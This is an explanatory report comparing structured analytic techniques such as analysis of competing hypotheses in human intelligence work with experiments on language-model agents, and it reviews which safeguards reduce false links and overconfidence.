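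The Curveball case was also a failure to share information. Some people in the CIA doubted him before the war, but their doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who relied on Curveball's claims in a speech to the United Nations. Agencies can reduce both kinds of error by sharing evidence and where it came from, so that analysts can find real connections and discard false ones. Sharing only conclusions helps much less. The WMD Commission observed that analysts working on Iraq already knew what their colleagues thought, and that most of them thought the same thing.

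### Which of these mechanisms appear in language models?

Researchers have measured a counterpart for most of the mechanisms in the Iraq case, though some of the matches are loose.

| On Iraq | Closest measurement in language models |
|---|---|
| Many reports came from one informant | Bara's combined estimates were overconfident when many reports described one memo |
| Later estimates treated earlier ones as facts | Xie and colleagues found that agent teams struggled to filter out errors that later agents had reused as context |
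| Analysts read ambiguous equipment as confirmation | GPT-5.2 rated coincidences nearly as highly as proven links in Mai and colleagues' stories |
| Some analysts avoided challenging the consensus | Soffer and colleagues' models sometimes gave up a right answer for a unanimous wrong one |
| Analysts read missing evidence as concealment | None |

The human cases match those of language model agents most closely when reports are repeated, because a person or program that counts copies as independent evidence will be overconfident. The match is weaker for the aluminium tubes, because the CIA's analysts had believed in an Iraqi nuclear programme for years, whereas a model reading Mai and colleagues' stories has no earlier conclusion to defend.

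Nobody seems to have tested whether models treat an empty search as a sign of concealment. GPT-5.2 did lower its ratings sharply when a story contained evidence against a link, but explicit contrary evidence is harder to explain away than missing evidence. Researchers could give agents records with no trace of a payment, tell half the agents that the suspect is known for hiding money, and see whether any agent becomes more suspicious after searching them.

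Career pressure does not clearly apply to agents, because they have no jobs to lose and no directors to offend. Models defer to colleagues with impressive titles, but this resembles respect for authority more than fear of punishment, and experiments with titles don't test how a model would respond to a threat.

Political demand has a closer equivalent in the prompt. Okumura's models dropped their caution when a user wanted business advice, and several of Baloyi and colleagues' chatbots described an invented group as an imminent threat because the instructions told them to. But a prompt is written down, so the newspaper can delete the instruction to find a corrupt network, run the same agents on the same documents and compare the two reports. The Iraq inquiries could only ask analysts, long afterwards, whether they had felt pressure.

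## Do structured analytic techniques make human analysts more accurate?

After the failures over September 11 and Iraq, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, and other Western countries made similar reforms. Analysts learn the techniques from manuals such as the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* and DIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), which accompanies the Defense Intelligence Agency's basic courses. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 review from the RAND Corporation, describe three families:

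- **Diagnostic** techniques lay out the reasoning behind a judgement. In a key assumptions check, analysts write down what they take for granted and ask whether it is true. They may also draw up indicators, a list of events that would show the situation is changing.
- **Contrarian** techniques challenge the accepted view. A devil's advocate argues against it, or two teams each make the best case for a rival conclusion.
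- **Imaginative** techniques, such as structured brainstorming and alternative scenarios, produce possibilities that nobody had considered.

The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a diagnostic method from the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, argued that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely, find evidence that fits it and look no further, although most of that evidence may fit other answers equally well. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps:

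1. List the possible explanations, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence, including assumptions and anything that is missing but ought to be there.
3. Draw a table with explanations across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and rate how well it fits each explanation.
4. Delete evidence that does not help to tell the explanations apart, and reword the explanations if necessary.
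5. Work down each column and try to disprove the explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if a crucial piece of evidence were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, not just the favourite.
8. Say what future events would suggest that the conclusion is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose the newspaper's human reporters want to know why one construction firm has won six contracts from the procurement board. They consider three explanations and rate five pieces of evidence against each one, from −2 (strongly inconsistent) to +2 (strongly consistent). In the usual version of ACH, only the negative ratings count towards an explanation's total.

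| Evidence | A: a board member favours a friend at the firm | B: the firm has the best prices | C: a procurement officer favours the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph shows the board member and the firm's director at a trade fair | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The firm made the lowest bid for five of the six contracts | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| The board member missed two of the six votes | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| A rival firm alleges that the board member leaked the budget | +2 | −2 | −1 |
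| Outside consultants, not the officer, scored the bids | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| **Total of negative ratings** | **−3** | **−2** | **−4** |

Explanation B ranks first because it has the least evidence against it. The photograph fits all three explanations, since people in the building trade go to trade fairs whether or not they are friends, so deleting it in step 4 changes none of the totals. A reporter who had listed only the evidence for a friendship would have counted the photograph as support.

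Suppose a second news site publishes a reworded version of the rival's allegation, and the reporters add it as a sixth piece of evidence. The totals become −3 for A, −4 for B and −5 for C. The friendship now ranks first, although the reporters have learned nothing new.

No step of ACH requires analysts to group evidence by its origin. Analysts are most likely to catch the mistake at step 6, because the result depends so heavily on the allegation. Heuer recommends going back to the original material at this step, and a reporter who did so would find the same rival behind both articles.

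### What the ratings leave out

Evidence can be consistent with every explanation and still favour one of them. If two friends would appear together in a trade fair photograph 30% of the time and two strangers 10%, the photograph triples the odds that the pair are friends. An analyst who marks it "consistent" in every column and deletes it loses that information. As an optional refinement, Heuer suggests estimating how probable the evidence would be under each explanation, which avoids this loss.

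The table also has no place for base rates, although real links are so rare that even tripled odds would leave a friendship unlikely.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, object that ACH ignores positive ratings. In their example, one explanation has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH ranks the second explanation higher because its negative ratings total −1 rather than −2, even though almost no evidence supports it. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but a single piece of evidence rarely disproves a claim about a particular event.

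Small differences in how people use the scale can also reverse the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence weakly contradict explanation P and three pieces contradict explanation Q more strongly. They all give P a total of −5. One gives Q three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and ranks P first. Another gives Q −2, −2 and −1, which produces a tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, gives Q three ratings of −1, for a total of −3, and ranks Q first.

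Counting only contradictions also gives an advantage to explanations that are hard to contradict. Suppose a reporter adds explanation D, that the board member favours the firm and hides it well. A careful conspirator might miss some votes and make sure the firm's bids were low, so none of the evidence contradicts D, which scores 0 and wins. A calculation with probabilities would give D less support, because an explanation that fits almost any behaviour does not make the observed behaviour especially likely.

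This flaw matters when analysts suspect deception. Heuer advises them not to dismiss the possibility until they have disproved it or searched systematically and found nothing. This advice is sensible against a skilled deceiver, but combined with the scoring rule, it could have strengthened the belief that Iraq was hiding its weapons.

In the chapter, Heuer describes the count of negative ratings as only a rough ranking and says that the analyst, not the table, must make the decision. Some of these objections therefore apply to a mechanical use of ACH that he warned against.

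### The explosion on the battleship *Iowa*

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an early test of ACH at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the American government. The participants were 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They investigated the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the USS *Iowa*. A crew member might have rammed the powder in too hard, friction might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device.

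Twelve participants read a tutorial on ACH and filled in a table as they went. The other twelve just read the evidence and filled in the table at the end. Everyone received 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

Cheikes and colleagues measured confirmation bias as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round of evidence supported it. With no bias, the correlation should be about zero.

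| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| No experience as an analyst | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experience as an analyst | 0.30 | 0.18 |

ACH seemed to help only people without experience, and the evidence for that is weak. The 0.77 figure comes from five people, and the statistical test treated each person's nine answers as independent. ACH also made no significant difference to how firmly people held to their first choice.

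Another result is closer to apophenia. Participants sometimes thought that evidence the experimenters considered irrelevant supported or contradicted an explanation. Without ACH, 78% of these misreadings favoured the explanation, compared with 52% with ACH. Participants who used ACH made more misreadings (101, against 78 in the other group), but the difference could be chance.

Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment can't show whether ACH made anyone more accurate.

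### Like-minded and mixed groups

Pirolli (2006), in *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence*, reports a test of ACH in groups, also using the *Iowa* case. The 27 participants, mostly students, used CACHE, software that let people see one another's tables and exchange messages. The experimenters gave each person a role, such as Navy expert, and early evidence that favoured one of the three explanations. By the end, the evidence supported all three equally, so the correct probability for each was 33%.

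Nine people worked in like-minded groups of three, nine worked in groups whose members each favoured a different explanation, and nine worked alone.

| | Belief in the favoured explanation after the first round | Belief at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 57% | 72% |
| Mixed groups | 56% | 47% |
| People working alone | 62% | 41% |

All of them used ACH, but the like-minded groups still grew more confident in a conclusion that the evidence did not favour, which is a laboratory example of collective apophenia. The mixed groups avoided this but did no better than people working alone. The sizes of these differences are very uncertain because there were only three groups of each kind.

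The tables could make the analysis look more thorough than it was. Each piece of evidence came with a one-sentence interpretation, supposedly written by another analyst. According to the software's records, members of the like-minded groups added an average of 39 items to their tables but opened only 35 to read the full text. Members of the mixed groups added 53 and opened 46. Both groups therefore rated some items using only someone else's summary.

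### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Two papers report this trial, so they count as one piece of evidence. Mandel and colleagues describe the analysts' probability judgements, and *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes how the analysts worked.

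The experimenters randomly assigned 25 analysts to half a day of ACH training before the task and 25 to the same training afterwards. All of them read about a captive from an invented region with four tribes: the Acanda (5% of the population), the Bango (20%), the Conda (30%) and the Dengo (45%). They learned twelve facts about the captive, such as age and language, and how common each characteristic was in each tribe. They then judged which tribe the captive belonged to.

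Unlike the *Iowa* case, this task has a calculable answer. If the twelve characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 46% for the Conda, 31% for the Dengo, 15% for the Bango and 8% for the Acanda.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Average error in the four probabilities (percentage points) | 26 | 21 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
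| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 60% | 4% |
| Correlation between ratings of the evidence and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

ACH users were much better at recognising which evidence was useful, but this did not make their conclusions more accurate. Picking a tribe at random would have been right 25% of the time, so neither group did well.

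Mandel and colleagues warn that ACH may make analysis worse. The difference in average error could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points in favour of ACH to 11 points against it. The data therefore don't show that ACH does harm, but they make a large benefit on this kind of task unlikely.

An analyst who reasoned perfectly from the twelve facts but ignored the population shares would have given the Acanda a 36% chance and the Conda 33%, and so picked the wrong tribe. ACH has no step for such base rates, which put its users at a disadvantage. The disadvantage is realistic, because the base rates are far more unequal when the newspaper looks for links than the sizes of these tribes.

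The trial tested ACH as analysts use it, which is not quite how the manuals describe it. Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts ranked the tribes by contradictory evidence alone, while 19 added up the evidence for and against. Of the 25 untrained analysts, 16 drew a table without being told to. Official instructions also differ. Dhami and colleagues note that a British defence manual uses the name ACH for a method in which analysts score how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation and then add up the scores.

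### Correcting judgements afterwards

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' probabilities after the analysts had finished. The simplest problem to fix was that the four probabilities added up to too much. When an analyst gave 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, a total of 120%, the researchers subtracted 5 points from each to get 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. More generally:

corrected probability = stated probability − (sum of the stated probabilities − 1) / number of explanations

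(If this would make a probability negative, the method finds the closest set of valid probabilities instead.)

This correction reduced the 50 analysts' average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected answers reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging within groups of three gave most of the benefit.

These figures overstate how much insight the method adds. Someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25% would have had an average error of 13.5 points, which is better than the typical analyst even after the correction. About two-thirds of the improvement from 23 to 9 could therefore come from moving extreme answers towards the middle. Mandel and colleagues found that averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount.

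However, larger groups were also better at putting the four tribes in the right order, and averaging random answers did not have that effect. The analysts had worked alone, so their mistakes could partly cancel out when their answers were averaged.

An agency can also recalibrate judgements using analysts' past records. Earlier research by Mandel and Alan Barnes found that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that making the forecasts more extreme removed much of the bias. One common way to do this is to raise the odds to a power:

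new odds = (old odds)ᵏ

With *k* = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. For overconfident analysts, *k* should be below 1. With *k* = 0.5, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. The newspaper would need a record of its reporters' earlier judgements to choose *k*, because using a value above 1 for overconfident reporters would make false links look even more certain.

Mandel and colleagues also cite a comparison from a prediction market inside the American intelligence agencies, where analysts made individual forecasts and could see the combined forecast. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than those the usual process produced on the same questions.

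### Do analysts have the bias that ACH is meant to cure?

Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Many experiments on these biases have had fewer than 50 participants, but Whitesmith points out that a small sample can still be enough to detect an effect. Whitesmith also combined the results of earlier experiments in the chapter *Predicting Serial Position Effects* and found no compelling evidence that the biases work differently in intelligence analysis. The amount of information, reliance on memory and accountability probably all affect how much the order of evidence matters.

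A trial with 191 law students (Maegherman et al., 2020) also found no benefit from ACH. The students read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Some had been trained in ACH, and the others had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, so there was little bias for ACH to correct. The groups also gave similar estimates of the suspect's guilt, and only about a third of the trained students said they had used the ACH table.

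The design of the table may itself be a problem. In a more recent experiment, 161 students and staff at a British university used twelve pieces of evidence to choose between two explanations. Some saw the standard ACH table, some saw a table with the explanations down the side, and others read the same information as text. People with the explanations down the side, who could read everything about one explanation along a single row, were less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. The standard table did not make people pay more attention to the credibility of the evidence.

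The same researchers tested 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied on supporting evidence, and 15% relied on contradictory evidence, as ACH recommends. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only three of the nine who relied on contradictory evidence did.

These results suggest that many analysts do not need a technique to make them consider contrary evidence. But the tables in both experiments already showed whether each piece of evidence supported or contradicted an explanation. An analyst who reads a trade fair photograph as a sign of friendship makes the mistake earlier, when deciding what the evidence means.

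### Devil's advocates and brainstorming

Research on devil's advocacy and brainstorming, much of it from outside intelligence work, is more favourable than research on ACH. In the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart reviewed a random sample from more than 2,000 studies and found moderate to strong evidence for all three techniques. Further experiments had strengthened the case against ACH by 2023, but not the case against the other two.

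Even the dissertation gives little support to ACH's central rule of looking for contradictions, and concludes that weighing evidence matters more. Mandel and colleagues reject Coulthart's favourable verdict on ACH altogether, because the studies behind it were small, often lacked proper control groups and rarely measured accuracy.

How well brainstorming works depends on how a group does it. Five people talking together usually produce fewer ideas than five people working alone, even after researchers remove duplicates from the separate lists. Coulthart also found that working face to face reduces creativity. The newspaper's reporters should therefore write down their own explanations for the firm's contracts before they meet. Brainstorming can add an innocent explanation that nobody had considered, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

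A devil's advocate helps by raising objections and information that the group would otherwise have missed. But Artner and colleagues cite studies in which the technique did not lead people to really re-examine their assumptions, and some in which it made them more confident in their original view. A group may believe it has tested its conclusion when it has only heard a colleague argue an assigned position. Someone who actually doubts the conclusion might be more useful.

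### The value of an audit trail

Defenders of structured techniques reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. Heuer recommends ACH for controversial questions partly because the table leaves an audit trail of what analysts considered and how they reached their judgement. An editor who disagrees with a report could find and challenge the rating that led to its conclusion. In the case of the aluminium tubes, analysts would have rated how well the tubes fit the rocket hypothesis as well as the centrifuge hypothesis.

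The tribes experiment raises doubts about this benefit too. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached conclusions that did not match their own tables, so a reader who relied on those tables would have misunderstood how the analysts reached their answers. All 16 untrained analysts whose reasoning Dhami and colleagues could follow reached conclusions that matched their preceding work. ACH users also applied their scoring rules less consistently.

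Artner and colleagues looked for benefits of structured techniques in 63 finished intelligence reports from the CIA, the DIA and the National Intelligence Council. The 18 reports that openly used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the others assumed that current trends would continue. Most of the reports with alternative scenarios did not explain how the analysts had produced those scenarios. The reviewers knew which reports had used the techniques and did not check whether the judgements turned out to be right. The analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects that already called for several scenarios.

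Many analysts told Artner and colleagues that the techniques take too long. In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one agency, a third said they never used the techniques, but analysts under more time pressure were not significantly less likely to use them. Training and a belief in the techniques' value were better predictors of use.

Defenders also argue that short laboratory tasks understate what the techniques can do. Mandel and colleagues reply that if ACH does not help with a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to help with a messy one. This reply does not fully answer the objection, because the instructions in the tribes experiment named all four possible answers and supplied all the evidence, which left participants almost nothing to do in the first two steps of ACH. Those steps might be the most valuable ones in a real investigation, since a reporter who never thinks of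 the low-price explanation can't rate how well the evidence fits it. ACH is also supposed to reduce the strain on memory, but twelve facts on a sheet of paper cause little strain.

A fairer test would give analysts several days, a large, disorganized file, and no list of possible answers. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, even in 2025 or 2026. None of the existing experiments measured how often analysts drew false links.

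## Do the same techniques help language models?

Structured techniques take analysts a long time, but a language model can list explanations, rate the evidence against each and argue the opposite case within minutes. But nobody seems to have published a test of ACH on its own with language models. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) describes a small related experiment where models look for terrorist plots in ten documents, either freely or in fixed steps. The experiment scores the relevant facts they extract and whether their hypotheses match an answer key, so it doesn't count the false plots they propose.

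### Expert reports without their conclusions

The largest test so far is HypoArena, which Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Before the Action*. They built 988 cases from documents by experts, 625 of them from research papers. The other 363 came from investigations: financial analyses of companies, engineers' reports on computer failures, and official American reports on transport and chemical accidents. An agent running on GPT-5.4 rebuilt each case to keep facts such as times and instrument readings but leave out the conclusion. A second agent checked that the case did not reveal the conclusion. Human experts examined 60 cases and found that 92% met all their criteria.

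Fifteen models proposed explanations for every case in two modes. In the baseline mode, they answered in a single step. In the agent mode, they could choose from twelve structured techniques and run several in a row, each using the results of the one before. The techniques included ACH, brainstorming, devil's advocacy and the premortem, in which the model assumes its leading explanation is wrong and works out why.

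Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared the answers in pairs, and a statistical method turned its verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. The table shows how the ratings changed when models used the techniques.

| Model | Rating without techniques | Change, all cases | Change, investigations | Change, research papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1308 | +88 | +144 | +33 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1578 | +19 | +72 | −34 |
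| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1645 | +7 | +11 | +4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1623 | +6 | +24 | −11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1537 | −44 | −34 | −54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1643 | −58 | −15 | −101 |
| Average of all 15 models | 1501 | 0 | +25 | −25 |

If the points work as they do in chess, a gain of 88 means that the answer with techniques beats the one without them about 62% of the time. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rating to begin with, but across the 15 models there was almost no relation between a model's initial rating and how much it gained. (Newer versions of Claude and GPT have since come out.)

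The type of case seems to matter more. The techniques raised the ratings of 11 models on the investigations and lowered the ratings of 12 on the research papers. One possible reason is that the models could submit several explanations for an investigation but only one for a research paper, so a technique that broadens the search could help less with the papers. The newspaper's work is closer to an investigation, so the techniques may be more likely to help there.

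Seed 2.0 Pro also graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the techniques lowered the average grade of 12 of the 15 models. Zhong and colleagues break these grades down by criterion for the financial cases. The benchmark's closest measure of false links is contextual grounding, which covers whether specific facts support the explanation and whether the inference is warranted. Grades on this criterion fell for 13 of the 15 models.

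The average fall was only 0.2 points, but on the financial cases Kimi K2.5's grade for grounding fell from 4.52 to 3.66 while its rating rose by 207 points. The same judge therefore tended to prefer answers that it graded as less well grounded. Human experts' rankings of the models agreed closely with the judge's, especially in finance, but the published comparison does not separate answers written with the techniques from those written without them, so it is unclear whether experts would agree with the judge's preferences or with its grounding grades.

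### Explanations lost on the way

Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' intermediate work to find out why the techniques sometimes hurt. In several cases, a model had found a number of plausible explanations but left most of them out of its final answer, which they call candidate compression. In the newspaper example, the team would have considered low prices and a biased procurement officer in its notes but mentioned only the board member's friendship in its report. ACH is meant to prevent this, since Heuer tells analysts to report how likely all the explanations are.

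Zhong and colleagues present compression only as a possible cause and do not say how often it happened. Compression can't fully explain Opus 4.6's decline, because most of the decline came from the research papers, where a model had to submit a single hypothesis anyway. The judge's instructions also favoured a few well-grounded hypotheses over many loose ones, so a short list was not necessarily a disadvantage.

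HypoArena measures the quality of hypotheses, not the false-link rate. By design, it has no single right answer, so an explanation that is plausible but false can score as well as the true one. The investigations also start from something that needs explaining, such as an accident or a computer failure, so a model never has to recognise that two events are unrelated, which is the right answer for nearly all of the newspaper's pairs. Because the models chose their own techniques, the results can't show what ACH contributed.

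### A tidy report on Taiwan

In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, a post on the Predictive Defense blog, Robin Dimyanoglu (2026) describes a team of agents built as a weekend project. The agents worked through ten analytic steps to answer a question about China and Taiwan, and produced a tidy report. But its specifics came from the model's training data, not from the material the agents had collected.

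Such specifics may be true, but a reader can't trace them to a source, and they may be out of date. They also defeat the purpose of the analytic steps, because a table of evidence is useful only if that evidence shaped the conclusion. If several agents run on the same model, they may all remember the same thing, and the coordinator may mistake this shared memory for separate findings.

This is one practitioner's experience with one question, and Dimyanoglu cautions that the choice of model and the prompts may have affected the result. But other work has found a similar gap between presentation and analysis. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written expert reports, found that most models did relatively well on structure and style but worse on analytical soundness. In *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024), models wrote good reports from the evidence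 they received but struggled with deeper analysis. One model treated two people as the same person because their names were similar, the kind of false link the newspaper fears.

### Putting the structure into the calculation

A model may not follow a technique that its prompt tells it to use. It may fill in a table and then ignore it, as some people using ACH did in the tribes experiment. Some newer systems avoid this by having a program calculate the conclusion.

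Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, describe a system that works in three stages:

1. A model splits a claim into smaller claims, and splits those again if necessary, until agents can check each one.
2. Agents research the smallest claims and give each a probability.
3. The model chooses a weight for each smaller claim and a constant, and a formula combines the probabilities:

probability of the claim = constant + (weight 1 × probability 1) + (weight 2 × probability 2) + …

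Suppose the newspaper wants to know whether a board member steers contracts to a friend. The agents put the chance that the two are friends at 30%, and the chance that the board member influenced the scoring of the bids at 20%. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3 and a constant of 0.05:

0.05 + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.26

If an agent overestimates the chance of a friendship by 20 percentage points, the result rises by only 10. This makes the formula stable, but poorly suited to some claims. If the agents learn that the board member had no influence on the scoring, the second probability falls to zero and the accusation fails, but the formula still gives it a 20% probability. Cheng and colleagues also tried logical formulas, which can handle such cases by multiplying probabilities, but these were less accurate in their tests.

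The system was tested on 736 events from prediction markets and financial markets, mostly using OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025. The table gives the share of events for which the system preferred the best option. Random guessing was right 48% of the time.

| | Basic web search | OpenAI's Deep Research | Agent that writes and runs code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent judges the whole claim | 53.9% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
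| Agents check smaller claims, and a model combines them | 63.2% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Agents check smaller claims, and the formula combines them | 65.6% | 71.1% | 70.1% |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from splitting the claim and checking the parts. The formula added only 1 to 2 points, but it made the results more consistent when Cheng and colleagues ran the same question repeatedly.

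The effect on overconfidence was mixed. With basic search, the system's average confidence in its preferred option rose from 65% to 86%, much more than its accuracy did. With Deep Research, confidence hardly changed while accuracy improved, so the gap between them narrowed. The Brier score (here multiplied by 100) improved from 26.7 to 24.2 with basic search, slightly better than the 25 that results from giving every option a probability of 50%.

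Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works best when the smaller claims are independent. If the newspaper's agents rate "they know each other", "they have met recently" and "they move in the same circles" as likely, all because of one photograph from a trade fair, the formula will count the photograph three times.

Other systems put structure into different parts of the process:

- *REPORT-OPS* (2026), which writes reports on the running of supercomputers, has an automatic check on evidence. With the check, its measure of evidence discipline rose from 41% to 90%. Merely turning the raw evidence into structured records raised the accuracy of its explanations only from 31% to 34%.
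- Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had models carry out every step of an established method for weighing several criteria. The models' judgements on legal questions and university rankings moved closer to those of experts, which is not quite the same as becoming more accurate.
- Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes a threshold that an explanation must reach before a system commits to it. Below the threshold, the system reports the competing explanations and what evidence would decide between them. Pareschi demonstrates this with worked examples but does not measure how often it prevents errors.

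An undecided answer can be useful to an editor. In a demonstration of *GroundWork* (2026), a tool for comparing arguments with documents, an analyst entered two competing five-year judgements, and the evidence did not favour either one. A fluent report in favour of one judgement might have hidden this. But a high threshold for reporting links also suppresses real ones, as it does in the newspaper's detector.

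### Why a remedy for people may miss a model's faults

Heuer designed analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for people, who can keep only a few things in mind and tend to settle on the first good answer. A model can read a short file all at once and has no reputation to protect. It may instead go wrong earlier, when it rates the evidence. GPT-5.2, for example, rated coincidences nearly as highly as proven links, and entering such ratings in an ACH table does not correct them.

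In the newspaper's ACH table, the photograph from the trade fair fitted all three explanations, and low prices came first with −2, ahead of friendship with −3. Suppose a model that reads too much into trade fairs fills in the table instead, and rates the photograph as strong evidence of friendship (+2) and weak evidence against the other two explanations (−1 each). Low prices now also total −3, so friendship ties for first place, though the table looks just as careful as before.

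Some techniques could even encourage false links. The HypoArena library describes one, chronology, as a way to "reveal hidden causal connections". In another, what-if analysis, the analyst assumes that an alternative outcome is true and works backwards to construct a path to it. Such techniques may help a person who stopped looking too soon. But Ishikawa and colleagues' models found regularities in random numbers because the prompt asked for them, so telling a model that it can report no pattern may help more than giving it another reason to search. Nobody seems to have tested this with structured techniques.

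More steps do not necessarily produce better judgements either. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time*, which tested 13 models on data that change over time, reports that judgements often became more convoluted and less reliable when the models had longer to reason. The models also struggled to express uncertainty and to document how they reached their conclusions, which weakens the case for an audit trail.

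Giving each agent a different technique does not make their errors independent. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a system for finding software faults in heavy vehicles, in which several agents investigate the same incident with different techniques. The system counts agreement on a cause as corroboration, which is reasonable only to the extent that different techniques lead to different mistakes. Different ways of breaking down a problem made little difference in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment.

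More promisingly, the same system requires every agent to list at least one piece of evidence against its own explanation, or state that it found none. Outlining alternative explanations was also part of the reminder that lowered models' ratings of coincidences in Mai and colleagues' experiments. The first steps of ACH might therefore lower those ratings too, though perhaps they would also lower ratings of real links.

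Structure also makes some errors easier for a program to catch. The newspaper could require every row of a table to quote a document the agents had saved, and a program could reject any row whose quotation was not in that document. This would have exposed details that came only from training data, but it would not stop a model from misreading a genuine photograph.

The American government has been funding another approach, in which AI criticises a human analyst's draft. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, announced the nearly four-year programme in *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), giving the Curveball case as an example of what it should prevent. According to the programme's page, IARPA's *REASON*, the software should work like a grammar checker, pointing out weaknesses in the reasoning and evidence the analyst has missed, including contrary evidence.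 IARPA planned for an independent team to test whether the resulting reports were better, but no results seem to have come out.

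## Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

IARPA's software would criticise a finished draft, but a team of agents can also guard against false links while it works. Most safeguards are simpler than a structured technique, and each addresses a different fault. Few have been tested on open-source material. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that, for now, models should help with collection and sorting while human analysts remain responsible for verification and reporting.

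### Private first judgements

The easiest safeguard is to have each agent record its verdict before it sees anyone else's. This prevents cascades, in which later agents ignore their own clues. Comparisons of debate with voting suggest that a vote on first answers is often about as accurate as a vote after discussion.

Recording each agent's first verdict helps only if somebody uses the record. The models in Qu and colleagues' experiment also answered alone first, but they still changed most of their right answers when six other agents agreed on a wrong one. A coordinator should therefore keep the first verdicts and, when an agent changes its verdict, ask for a reason other than the other agents' agreement, such as a new document.

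Keeping agents from reading one another's reports does not prevent errors that they all make separately. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, five analysts separately read social media posts that were true but suggested a false story, and both a majority vote and a judge accepted most of the false stories. The experiments had no comparison group of analysts who could read one another's reports, so they don't show how many errors the separation prevented.

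### Counting origins instead of reports

If two websites describe the same trade fair photograph, the newspaper has only one independent source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether models detect this kind of shared origin. It contains 100 sets of five web pages about invented subjects, such as the founding date of a town called Veramoor. All five pages in a set depend on one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. In 96 matched sets, at least two independent records support the same claim.

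Seven of the twelve models presented the weakly sourced claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. The other five (GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models) did so in at most 5%. These five also accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims, so they were not rejecting everything.

But some of the five were reacting to the forum post's tone. Jiao and colleagues ran a second test in which every page had the same neutral style and only the citations between pages differed. The table shows how often models called the claim established.

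| Model | Pages share one origin | Pages rest on two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

Only the first three clearly used the citations. The newspaper would need this ability, because people who copy a rumour onto a website seldom admit that they are guessing.

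A model may also trace a claim correctly and then fail to use the result. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak origins. But when it answered from its own written summary of the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. Adding its own one-word classification of the source to the summary reduced that number to 3.

The most effective arrangement had Opus read the pages once and pass its classification, along with the summaries, to four cheaper models. The cheaper models then accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones. This works because they follow the label, but they also follow it when it is wrong. When a deliberately poor classifier marked weak claims as independently supported, the cheaper models accepted 159 of 164.

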